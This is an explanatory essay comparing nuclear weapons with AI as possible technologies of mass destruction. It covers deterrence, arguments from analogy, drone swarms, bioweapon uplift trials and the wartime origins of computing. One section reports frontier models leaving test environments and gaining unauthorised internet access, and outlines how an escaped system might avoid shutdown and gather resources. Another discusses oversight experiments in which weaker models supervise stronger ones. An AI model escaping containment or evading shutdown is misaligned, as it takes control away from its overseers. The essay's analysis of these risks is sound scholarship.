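# Comparing nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence as technologies of mass destruction

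## The two technologies and the uses of the comparison

A nuclear weapon is a bomb or warhead that draws its energy from the nuclei of atoms. Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work people usually do by thinking, such as reading, writing, planning or recognising what is in a picture. The United States built the first nuclear weapons in a secret wartime programme, the Manhattan Project, and in August 1945 dropped two on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Scientists, strategists, politicians and the heads of AI companies now often compare the two technologies. Some mean that AI could become a technology of mass destruction, one whose use or failure can kill very many people at once. Others mean that states will compete for AI as they competed for the bomb, or that governments should control the two in similar ways. All of these are "nuclear analogies", arguments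 that reason from the history, strategy or control of nuclear weapons to a conclusion about AI.

### Nuclear weapons and deterrence

The bombs of 1945 worked by fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, uranium or plutonium, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. If enough material sits close together (a critical mass), this chain reaction grows explosively in a tiny fraction of a second. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which only about one kilogram underwent fission, according to *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* from RERF, the Japanese-American foundation that studies the survivors' health. That kilogram gave an explosion equal to about 15,000 tons of TNT, or 15 kilotons. Fusion weapons, also known as thermonuclear or hydrogen bombs, add a second stage in which light nuclei join together.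 Fusion needs heat and pressure like those inside the sun, so designers use a fission explosion to start it, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101* explains. The first full test, in 1952, yielded 10.4 million tons (megatons), about 700 times the Hiroshima bomb according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. An American test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons when its designers had expected six, and a Soviet test in 1961 reached about 50.

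Nobody knows exactly how many people the two bombs of 1945 killed. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation gives 90,000 to 166,000 deaths in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki within two to four months. The ranges are wide because military personnel records were destroyed, whole families died and left no one to report them, and the number of forced labourers in each city is unknown. Hiroshima had about 345,000 people at the time, so the bomb killed between a quarter and a half of them. The single figures in common use fall within these ranges. The City of Hiroshima estimates roughly 140,000 dead by the end of 1945, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2017) gives 74,000 for Nagasaki.

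No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than it could gain. The threat works only if the attacker believes that its victim could still carry it out. A state that keeps its whole arsenal on a few airfields might lose everything in the first hour, which tempts a rival to strike first and the state itself to fire early. Deterrence therefore depends on assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing its first strike. Missile submarines help provide this ability because an enemy cannot easily find them all at once. When two rivals both have it, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction, or MAD, and neither side can gain by striking first.

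Nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear deterrence, so it is hard to establish how much of the peace since 1945 deterrence explains. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts nine nuclear-armed states and an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, thinks that the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, challenges the logic of deterrence. His colleague Matt Korda doubts that leaders in some authoritarian nuclear states will receive accurate information in a crisis, or act rationally on it. Deterrence requires both, because a threat can restrain only leaders who understand it and weigh the consequences.

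### Frontier models and AI agents

The AI systems central to this comparison are very large mathematical functions. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, and often on pictures and computer code, by adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) until the model predicts the material well. Further training makes the model better at answering questions and completing tasks. Developers do not program these abilities line by line, and they often learn what a model can do only by testing it.

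A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so this year's frontier models will soon be ordinary. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives a stricter definition, taken from earlier work by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in which "frontier AI" means highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. This definition includes the possibility of danger, but people who compare AI with the bomb disagree about how large the danger is. The first definition is better for this comparison because it leaves that question open.

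An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. For example, an agent fixing a faulty program reads the files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. By the autumn of 2026, the leading systems could write and run substantial programs, look for weaknesses in other people's software, and keep working on computer tasks that take a skilled person many hours.

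People fear what others might do with such abilities, or what agents might do unsupervised, but a model is not itself a weapon in the way a warhead is. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an article for the security site War on the Rocks, lists misuses that experts have warned of, including biological weapons, cyberattacks on essential infrastructure and market manipulation. Gibbons compares the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She finds the comparison useful as a warning about how much can depend on one person's decision. But a launch order directly sends the missiles, while the harm from a released model comes later, through users the company head has never met.

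### Who makes the comparison

Writers have likened AI to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. Gibbons, writing on 29 September 2026, judges that the nuclear comparison has won out over the rest. Recent examples are plentiful, and they point in different directions:

- In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended, in its 2024 report, a programme on that model to race for advanced AI.
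- Also in 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took mutual assured destruction as the pattern for a strategy to keep rival states from seizing dominance through AI.
- Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, since both carry a risk of irreversible catastrophe. He sets this beside two other comparisons, with the Industrial Revolution and with the spread of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones.
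- In September 2026 The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* set the latest warnings from AI company staff beside the magazine's own articles of 1945, in which its editor, Freda Kirchwey, called for an international authority over the bomb.

Wright took from the Manhattan Project the idea of a race that America should win, while The Nation concluded from the same years that rivals had missed a chance to cooperate. People who agree that AI is like the bomb can disagree about almost everything else, so it helps to look at how such an argument gets from its premises to its conclusion.

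### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form. Applied to the present case, it runs:

1. Nuclear weapons (the source) and AI (the target) share some feature P.
2. Nuclear weapons have a further feature Q.
3. Therefore AI has Q too, or something similar to Q.

The conclusion does not follow with certainty, and the strength of its support varies enormously, as two cases from the encyclopedia show. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets resemble the Earth in orbiting the sun, turning on an axis and, in several cases, having moons. He thought it not unreasonable that they might also hold living creatures. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine and saw that one of them made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect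 previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also kill pain, and later tests on animals and people proved him right. Schaumann's argument was stronger even though Reid listed more similarities, because a drug's structure affects what it does in the body, which gave Schaumann a reason to expect that a compound sharing these features with morphine would also kill pain.

Adding up similarities therefore settles little. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed two conditions for a good argument from analogy. In the source, the known similarities must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and no essential part of that connection may be known to be missing in the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the causal condition too strict as a general rule, since it would exclude good analogies in mathematics, but it seems a fair standard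 for arguments about weapons and policy. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. The fact that AI is software and a bomb is metal therefore matters only when the argument depends on the bomb being made of metal.

An inference about secrecy passes the test. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded in 2022 that a leading AI project should expect leaks too, and should not put off its safety research until just before it succeeds, because rivals would be close behind and little time would remain. In both cases, many people hold valuable knowledge that a capable rival badly wants. The knowledge gets out because any of them could reveal it and the rival has good reason to look for someone who will.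 This mechanism does not depend on the physics of nuclear weapons. If anything, the problem is worse for AI, since a thief can copy a model's weights as a file, while plutonium has to be physically moved. Ord also expects ideas to leak at a rate similar to that of the wartime programmes, but this claim has less support because that rate depended on the particular spies and guards involved.

Fear of retaliation has kept states from using nuclear weapons, but this does not show that it will keep people from using AI to cause mass destruction, even if AI becomes capable of it. Deterrence depends on whether the attacker can be identified and has something to lose, not on the scale of destruction. A missile can be traced to a government with cities to lose. If a small group with no territory had the same warhead, the weapon would be just as powerful, but the threat of retaliation would be much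 weaker. Many of the harms that people fear from AI look more like the second case, with an unknown user, a publicly available model, and perhaps weeks of doubt about who did it.

Deterrence may still have a place in AI strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of it that works through a different mechanism, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, each power could attack the infrastructure that a rival's AI projects depend on, and this shared vulnerability would discourage any one of them from trying to dominate the others through superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Whether this would work depends on facts about AI, such as whether rivals could detect the attempt in time and reach the right data centres. Nuclear history can help us identify these questions, but we need evidence about AI to answer them.

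### What scholars have done with the analogy

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, has made the most complete survey of how scholars use the nuclear case. She searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and then checked the reference lists of the works she found. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly to include Cold War arms races and nuclear institutions. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging substantively with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons. She sorted the remaining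 43 works by the problem they address.

One group of comparisons concerns the early development of a transformative technology. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried before the bomb existed to persuade his colleagues to keep fission research secret, and found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. A second group, which includes MAIM, concerns international security. A third concerns international institutions and agreements, and includes much discussion of an AI agency modeled on the nuclear one. The last group concerns safety regulation within a country and draws more on nuclear power stations than on bombs. Akash Wasil and colleagues, for example, recommend a principle from reactor regulation that requires developers to demonstrate that certain risks stay below a preset threshold. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic, perhaps because it draws on an industry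 that regulators already license and inspect.

Critics of the analogy usually list differences between the two technologies, starting with AI being general-purpose, unlike a warhead. Hatz argues that these critics overlook much of what the comparison is used for in the 43 works. She identifies three functions of the comparison that require the technologies to have something in common but not to be closely similar.

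The nuclear domain supplies *conceptual language*, because strategists spent decades developing theories of deterrence, stability and arms control. Her best example is a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, which combines the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with features of a patent race, which the first to finish wins. In their model, spending on safety can increase the total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Stafford and colleagues reached this result, which Cold War history alone would not have yielded, by borrowing nuclear concepts and changing them where AI differs from nuclear weapons.

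The comparison also offers *cautionary lessons* about what to avoid. Hatz claims that close similarity is unnecessary, but some of these lessons still require similarity in a particular respect. Ord's warning about secrecy, for example, is an ordinary argument by analogy with a negative conclusion, so it depends on whether the two projects are alike in the relevant way. Hatz also has in mind lessons drawn from the differences. For example, a policy that worked for nuclear materials because they are physical and traceable is unlikely to work for AI software, which is neither. This is useful, but strictly it only removes a reason to be confident in the policy. Showing that the policy would fail requires evidence about AI.

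The remaining use of the comparison is to *widen the policy imagination*. Between 1944 and 1951 serious people proposed plans for international control that would have looked naive a few years earlier, and this precedent makes it easier to discuss bold plans today. The analogy need not be close to serve this purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments meant to make a conclusion more probable from arguments meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation, and a precedent can serve as the second kind without serving as the first. But it can do so equally well for any ambitious plan. The Manhattan Project is also a precedent, and Gibbons thinks that framing AI in terms of it is steering American policy off course.

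A review of this kind can show how scholars reason, but not that they reason well or that governments which followed their advice would be safer. Its selection rules favour authors who had already decided that the nuclear case holds lessons for AI, so a high proportion of useful comparisons among the works it covers is weak evidence about the analogy in general. Hatz repeats two warnings from those works. Ord points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can check what would have happened had the scientists or statesmen of the 1940s acted differently. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that the sample size is one.

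## Whether AI is a technology of mass destruction

The United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments gave "weapon of mass destruction" its diplomatic definition in August 1948, when it had to decide which weapons lay outside its remit. The definition covered atomic explosives, weapons made from radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the others on the list. AI would have to qualify under that last clause. The bar is lower than it sounds today, because nobody had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1948 and "the atomic bomb" still meant a weapon like the one dropped on Hiroshima.

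American criminal law also uses the phrase "weapon of mass destruction" for much smaller weapons. Section 2332a of Title 18 of the United States Code covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, as well as any "destructive device", which includes ordinary bombs, grenades and mines. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Prosecutors used it against Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, who with his brother set off two home-made bombs that killed three people at the Boston Marathon in 2013.

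A language model contains no explosive, toxin or germ, so it falls outside the American definition however much harm it does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, covers harm from a model even if the model is not itself a weapon. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The incidents it lists include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model's escape from its developer's control.

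These definitions mix together three properties that a technology can have separately:

- **Purpose.** Did the designers build it to kill or destroy?
- **Scale.** How many people could one use, or one failure, kill?
- **Directness.** How much else has to happen between the use and the deaths?

A technology of mass destruction, as defined here, has to pass only the test of scale, since a failure can kill as many people as an attack. But it still matters how directly the technology causes those deaths. Germany's synthetic ammonia plants supplied much of its explosive in the First World War, yet hardly anyone would call fertiliser chemistry a technology of mass destruction. The longer the path from use to death, the more chances people have to interrupt it, and the less sense it makes to attribute all the deaths to the first step.

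### A warhead and a swarm

A thermonuclear warhead passes all three tests. It was built to destroy cities, and even if its owners say its purpose is to deter, the threat works only because of that design. A single weapon today could kill hundreds of thousands of people. After launch, the remaining steps are mostly physical processes, and only a malfunction or an interceptor can stop it.

A swarm of autonomous weapons is the closest AI equivalent to a warhead. It is a large group of drones that coordinate with one another and attack without a human operator choosing each target. Swarms are designed to kill and do so directly, so whether they are a technology of mass destruction depends on how many people they could kill. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke argue that swarms are not yet a global catastrophic risk. They set the threshold for such a risk at one million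 deaths, across several regions of the world, within anything from minutes to several years. They chose a figure between those in an influential earlier definition, which treated 10,000 deaths as too few and 10 million as enough.

Maas and colleagues compare the cost of drone swarms with that of existing weapons of mass destruction. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has suggested that small anti-personnel drones could cost as little as $100 each. If half of them hit their targets, an attack with 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones, or $20 million. Doubling that to cover delivery brings the total to $40 million. A North Korean nuclear warhead costs an estimated $18 million to $53 million, and an American Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms look somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction,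 but that a state might still prefer drones because it can build them without fissile material.

Their other main argument, about production, is out of date. They cite a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Jane's that buyers around the world would acquire about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. At Aguirre's success rate, killing a million people would take two million drones. But in March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in that year alone. Most of these need a human pilot, and soldiers use them up over months along a very long front, so the figure does not show that a single attack could kill a million people. But a shortage of drones is no longer a good reason to doubt it.

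The stronger reasons to doubt that drone swarms could cause mass destruction are problems that manufacturing cannot solve. An attacker would have to move hundreds of thousands of drones within range of several cities and launch them before anyone noticed or organised a defence. Very small drones are cheap but have little range, power or payload. Larger ones could carry chemical or biological agents, but the agent would then cause most of the deaths, and the attacker would need a supply of it. A terrorist group would find it especially hard to prepare on this scale in secret. States have the resources, but those most able to build such a force often have nuclear weapons already.

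The weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn, quoted by Maas and colleagues, thinks that a swarm could not match a large hydrogen bomb but could cause as much death and destruction as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If he is right, a large enough swarm would be a weapon of mass destruction under the 1948 definition's clause on future weapons, even if it killed fewer than a million people and so was not a global catastrophic risk. People who disagree about whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction may be using different thresholds.

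### A model that helps someone make a pathogen

A general AI model that helps someone produce a dangerous virus fails the test of purpose, since its developers built it to answer all kinds of questions. But the scale of the harm could exceed that of any single warhead, because a virus, unlike an explosion, reproduces. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people.

However, the person still has to want to do it, obtain materials, do laboratory work that often fails, and release something that then spreads. The model can be responsible only for the difference it makes, which researchers call uplift. If N people attempt such an attack, each succeeds with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, and a success kills D people on average, the model adds N × (p₁ − p₀) × D expected deaths. When D is in the millions, even a small uplift matters. But excellent advice on one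 step barely raises the probability of success if people keep failing at another.

The best public evidence on p₁ − p₀ comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use language models and the rest had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, which by itself suggests no uplift.

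Only about nine people in the whole trial finished, though, so this comparison could have detected only a very large effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help).

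Tests of written work have given more worrying results. When Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon in 2025, those who used its model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The two findings are compatible because a model can greatly improve a plan without preventing its user from contaminating a sample. The laboratory trial is therefore decent evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not give novices the practical skills of a virologist. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from advice, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

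### A system that escapes its developers

The remaining case is a failure in which an AI system gets out of its developers' control and pursues an aim of its own, or one that they gave it carelessly. Nobody intends this, so the test of purpose does not apply. The harm could be anything from a nuisance to human extinction, and no past event narrows that range.

Much of the disagreement is about how directly AI could cause mass deaths. To kill people in large numbers, an escaped system would have to stay running somewhere, avoid being shut down, gain money, access or human helpers, and use these to cause physical harm. Some of the early steps have now happened. An essay published in Foreign Affairs in September 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian translation, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported frontier models leaving their test environments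 and gaining unauthorised access to the internet. The essay treats the meaning of these incidents as ambiguous because they caused no large-scale damage, which seems right. The incidents show that developers could not reliably contain such systems, but they are much weaker evidence about the later steps, which are harder.

A warhead meets every criterion, and a swarm meets all of them except possibly scale. The pathogen and the escaped system could cause harm on a larger scale, but the evidence for this is much weaker. So it is important to know where estimates of the worst outcomes come from, and the history of nuclear weapons offers an unusually close comparison.

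### Estimating the chance of extinction

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion heated the air enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat more nitrogen and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the bomb project, did the calculations and concluded that this would not happen. His colleagues kept checking until the first test, Trinity, in July 1945.

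The best-known written version came a year after the test. In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which works by comparing two rates. At a temperature T, fusing nitrogen produces energy at some rate G(T), while the hot gas loses energy as radiation at a rate L(T). The reaction can sustain itself only if it gains energy faster than it loses it, so the quantity to watch is a safety factor:

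S(T) = L(T) / G(T)

If S stays above 1, the fire goes out. Nobody had measured the nitrogen reaction properly, so the three physicists assumed it happened far more readily than they thought likely. Even so, S stayed above 1. It fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, which is about a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb. At such temperatures, fast electrons would also pass energy to light, cooling the gas and widening the margin.

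This kind of argument is called a bound. The physicists did not need to know how fast nitrogen burns, because they had shown that even an unrealistically high rate would be safe. But a bound holds only if the calculation includes every process that matters. An American test in 1954 far exceeded its expected yield because the bomb's designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium in it as inert. The 1946 report ends by calling further work "highly desirable", given the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data.

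A more famous figure is less well sourced. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. By her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was greater than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability, because the reaction was impossible. The 1946 report supports his denial, since it compares energy gained with energy lost and never converts that ratio into a probability. Compton may have been describing how much risk he would have tolerated, or Buck may have misunderstood him. Even as a threshold, that figure is not obviously cautious. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, before counting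 anyone born later.

Nobody has a comparable bound for AI. No known quantity corresponds to G or L, so estimates rest on judgement. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) over the coming century. Ord's corresponding estimate for nuclear war is about one in a thousand. Both numbers are based on one careful person's reading of the arguments, and they cover any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, including but not limited to extinction.

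In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, respondents gave a median answer of 5%. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome arising specifically from a failure to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is a case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. The researchers were probably forming estimates in response to the wording of the question rather than reporting stable ones. Their answers still show that many people in the field take the danger seriously, but they cannot substitute for a calculation like that of the safety factor S in 1946.

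In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at MIT proposed that AI developers do what Compton is supposed to have done and calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans would lose control of a vastly more capable AI. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, illustrates how the calculation might work. They had weaker language models try to supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a hunt for hidden flaws in computer code, and fitted curves relating success to the gap in general ability, measured on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player would normally win about ten games out of eleven, the supervisor succeeded 52% of the time in the debate game and 9% to 14% of the time in the others. Tegmark put the constant at around 90%.

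Tegmark's estimate of the Compton constant is more useful than a bare opinion because other people can repeat the experiments and challenge the assumptions. But it depends heavily on which game best resembles the real problem, and on whether the curves still hold for systems far beyond any that exist. The physicists of 1946 deliberately chose assumptions more pessimistic than the truth and still got a reassuring answer, whereas we do not know whether Tegmark's assumptions are too pessimistic or too optimistic. A high estimate is therefore a reason for caution and more investigation, but it is not a bound. A company might find it convenient to publish a low estimate, but that would not be a bound either.

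### The differences that critics point to

In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities and ten differences between the two technologies. The similarities include military applications, arms races, the risk of miscalculation, and uses in both peace and war. They describe only AI as general-purpose, decentralised, often openly available, lightly regulated, increasingly cheap and led by private companies, with no mass deaths so far, and they judge the differences more important than the similarities. By also listing "catastrophic risks" as a similarity, they assume what the tests of scale and directness are meant to examine.

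The Foreign Affairs essay makes several of the same points. Five of the critics' differences come up again and again, and they bear on different tests:

| Difference | Test it bears on | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI is general-purpose | Purpose | AI in general is not a weapon, though particular systems are |
| Software can be copied | Scale | One dangerous model could serve many attackers |
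| Private companies own it | None | Control is harder, whatever the danger |
| Developers release it to the public | Directness | An unknown user stands between developer and victim |
| No event like Hiroshima | Scale | The worst harms remain unproven |

Critics of the comparison rely most heavily on AI's generality. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* presents it as the main reason policy based on the nuclear analogy is conceptually flawed. Klyman and Piliero point out that a state can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those activities. AI has no such separation between peaceful and harmful uses, and a system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist design a nerve agent. They slightly overstate the separation in the nuclear case, since France extracts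 plutonium from used fuel to reuse it in power stations, but the contrast is real. However, the contrast is in what the technologies are used for, and a model's harmless uses do not make it less lethal in the wrong hands.

Copying makes matters worse. A warhead can explode once, while a model can help any number of people at the same time, which raises N in the formula for expected deaths. Klyman and Piliero point out that users can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model by giving it further training, and that anyone can download many models only a generation behind the best. This difference weakens the case for copying nuclear controls while strengthening the case that AI is dangerous. (The scarce chips on which AI depends are more like nuclear material, and the section on the race returns to them.)

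Private ownership has no bearing on whether AI is a technology of mass destruction. If a company had built the first hydrogen bomb, the bomb would have been just as powerful. Ownership does affect whether governments can stop or direct the technology, and the essay in Foreign Affairs rightly gives it more weight on that question, since commercial incentives push companies to move faster than regulators.

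The essay claims, in a passage that Gibbons quotes, that the public release of AI systems has "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world. No government has ever released warheads for the public to obtain and modify. Because the harm from a released system comes through other people, the developer may well be less to blame for it. But release also gives far more people a chance to cause harm, so the developer's indirect role does not make release safe.

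AI has had no Hiroshima, and of the differences between the two technologies, this one bears most closely on scale. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that it matters politically, because without such a shock the danger stays abstract and governments find it hard to build public support for oversight. But the absence of a disaster is weak evidence about the danger itself. On 5 August 1945 nuclear weapons had killed nobody in war, and the next day one destroyed Hiroshima. The scientists already knew how dangerous the weapons were because they understood the chain reaction and had tested a bomb three weeks earlier. For AI we have neither a comparable event nor a theory that predicts the harm, which leaves much more room for reasonable people to disagree about how bad it could get.

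### Nuclear winter as a better comparison

*Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to the 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It argues that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It proposes nuclear winter as a better model, in which harm spreads through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways. On this view, disinformation, political polarisation and convincing fake media have already begun such a process.

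In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years. Crops fail, even in countries far from any strike. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in Nature Food in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia, most of them from starvation. So even with nuclear weapons, most deaths might be indirect and depend on harvests, trade and whether governments shared food. This is a good reason not to dismiss AI risks merely because they are indirect.

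The comparison gives less support for counting the particular harms on the Stanford list as mass destruction. Nuclear winter starts with an identifiable event, and climate scientists can model each step from soot to reduced sunlight to smaller wheat harvests. Nobody has traced a similar path from polarisation or fake videos to mass death. Both may do great damage to a democracy and still not belong in a discussion of mass destruction.

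Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe indirect danger more precisely, using Ord's idea of an existential risk factor. This is something that might not destroy humanity by itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. War between great powers is the standard example. They argue that existing AI could be a risk factor without reaching human-level intelligence, for instance if fear of losing an AI race made governments less willing to cooperate and more willing to neglect safety. They aim to show that such pathways exist, and do not estimate how likely each one is or judge whether AI's benefits would outweigh the risks.

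One of these pathways involves nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues think that combining AI with nuclear weapons has significantly more potential for global catastrophe than drone swarms do, and they describe six ways in which using AI in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. For example, if software became good enough at analysing sensor data to find a rival's missile submarines, the rival could no longer be sure of being able to retaliate, which would remove much of what discourages a first strike. This could happen even if the software controlled no weapons and worked less well than both sides believed.

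## The wartime origins of the bomb, the computer and cybernetics

Computing and nuclear weapons have been connected since the 1940s, when some of the same people worked on both. This shared history is the basis for an argument that AI is still shaped by the war it came out of. Whether the argument holds depends on what early computers did for the bomb and how much of today's AI descends from those computers.

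### Calculation at Los Alamos

The scientists at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, could not design a bomb by trial and error because they had almost no uranium or plutonium to spare. The plutonium bomb was especially hard to design. It worked by implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it becomes critical. No formula gives the behaviour of metal under such a shock, so the staff had to recalculate the pressure and density at many points for each tiny step of time.

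At first people did the calculations by hand. *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s* (Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues, 1978) describes a group that worked with mechanical desk calculators. By 1944 it had 25 members, including soldiers, civilians and scientists' wives, and was the largest group in the laboratory's Theoretical Division. More than one person often did the same calculation to catch mistakes. That spring the laboratory added IBM punched-card machines, which businesses used for their accounts. The most important machine read two numbers from a card, multiplied them and punched the answer on the same card. A single problem took about three months, but with better methods the staff later finished nine in that time.

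The bombs of 1945 were therefore developed without electronic computers. Los Alamos did not have its own until 1952, and the machine it borrowed in the meantime began as an artillery project.

### ENIAC's first problem

The United States Army agreed in 1943 to pay for ENIAC, an electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania. The Army wanted it for firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim for a given range, wind and temperature. A person needed about 40 hours to calculate one trajectory, according to *December 1945*, a short history from the American Physical Society. ENIAC weighed 30 tons, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than a thousand times faster than its nearest electromechanical competitor.

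The mathematician John von Neumann connected the bomb project with the ENIAC computer. He advised both Los Alamos and the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland, which sponsored ENIAC, and he asked the physicist Nicholas Metropolis and his colleague Stanley Frankel to prepare a problem for the machine. Metropolis (1987) recalls in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* that von Neumann thought he could persuade the Army that a simple model of a thermonuclear reaction would test ENIAC more thoroughly than firing tables. Metropolis and Frankel went to see the computer in March 1945, but the war ended before their problem was ready.

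ENIAC first ran the problem on 10 December 1945, more than three months after Japan's formal surrender. Six women who had calculated trajectories by hand helped set it up without knowing what it was for. The program is still classified, and APS says only that it probably concerned the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, describe it more definitely as a greatly simplified model of how a fusion weapon would ignite. The physics resembled the wartime question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, except that the designers now wanted the reaction to sustain itself.

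Edward Teller, von Neumann and others reviewed the results at Los Alamos in the spring of 1946 and, according to Metropolis, were guardedly optimistic. But later calculations showed that the design would not work, and the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1952 used a different one.

### Following a neutron through a bomb

Improving fission bombs was a separate problem. The Hiroshima bomb had used up only a small part of its uranium, so a better design could get a far larger explosion from the same material. To compare designs, physicists needed to know how quickly neutrons would multiply before the core blew apart. They could estimate what a single neutron was likely to do in the next instant, but each neutron could collide, change direction and release others in so many sequences that nobody could solve the equations for all of them together.

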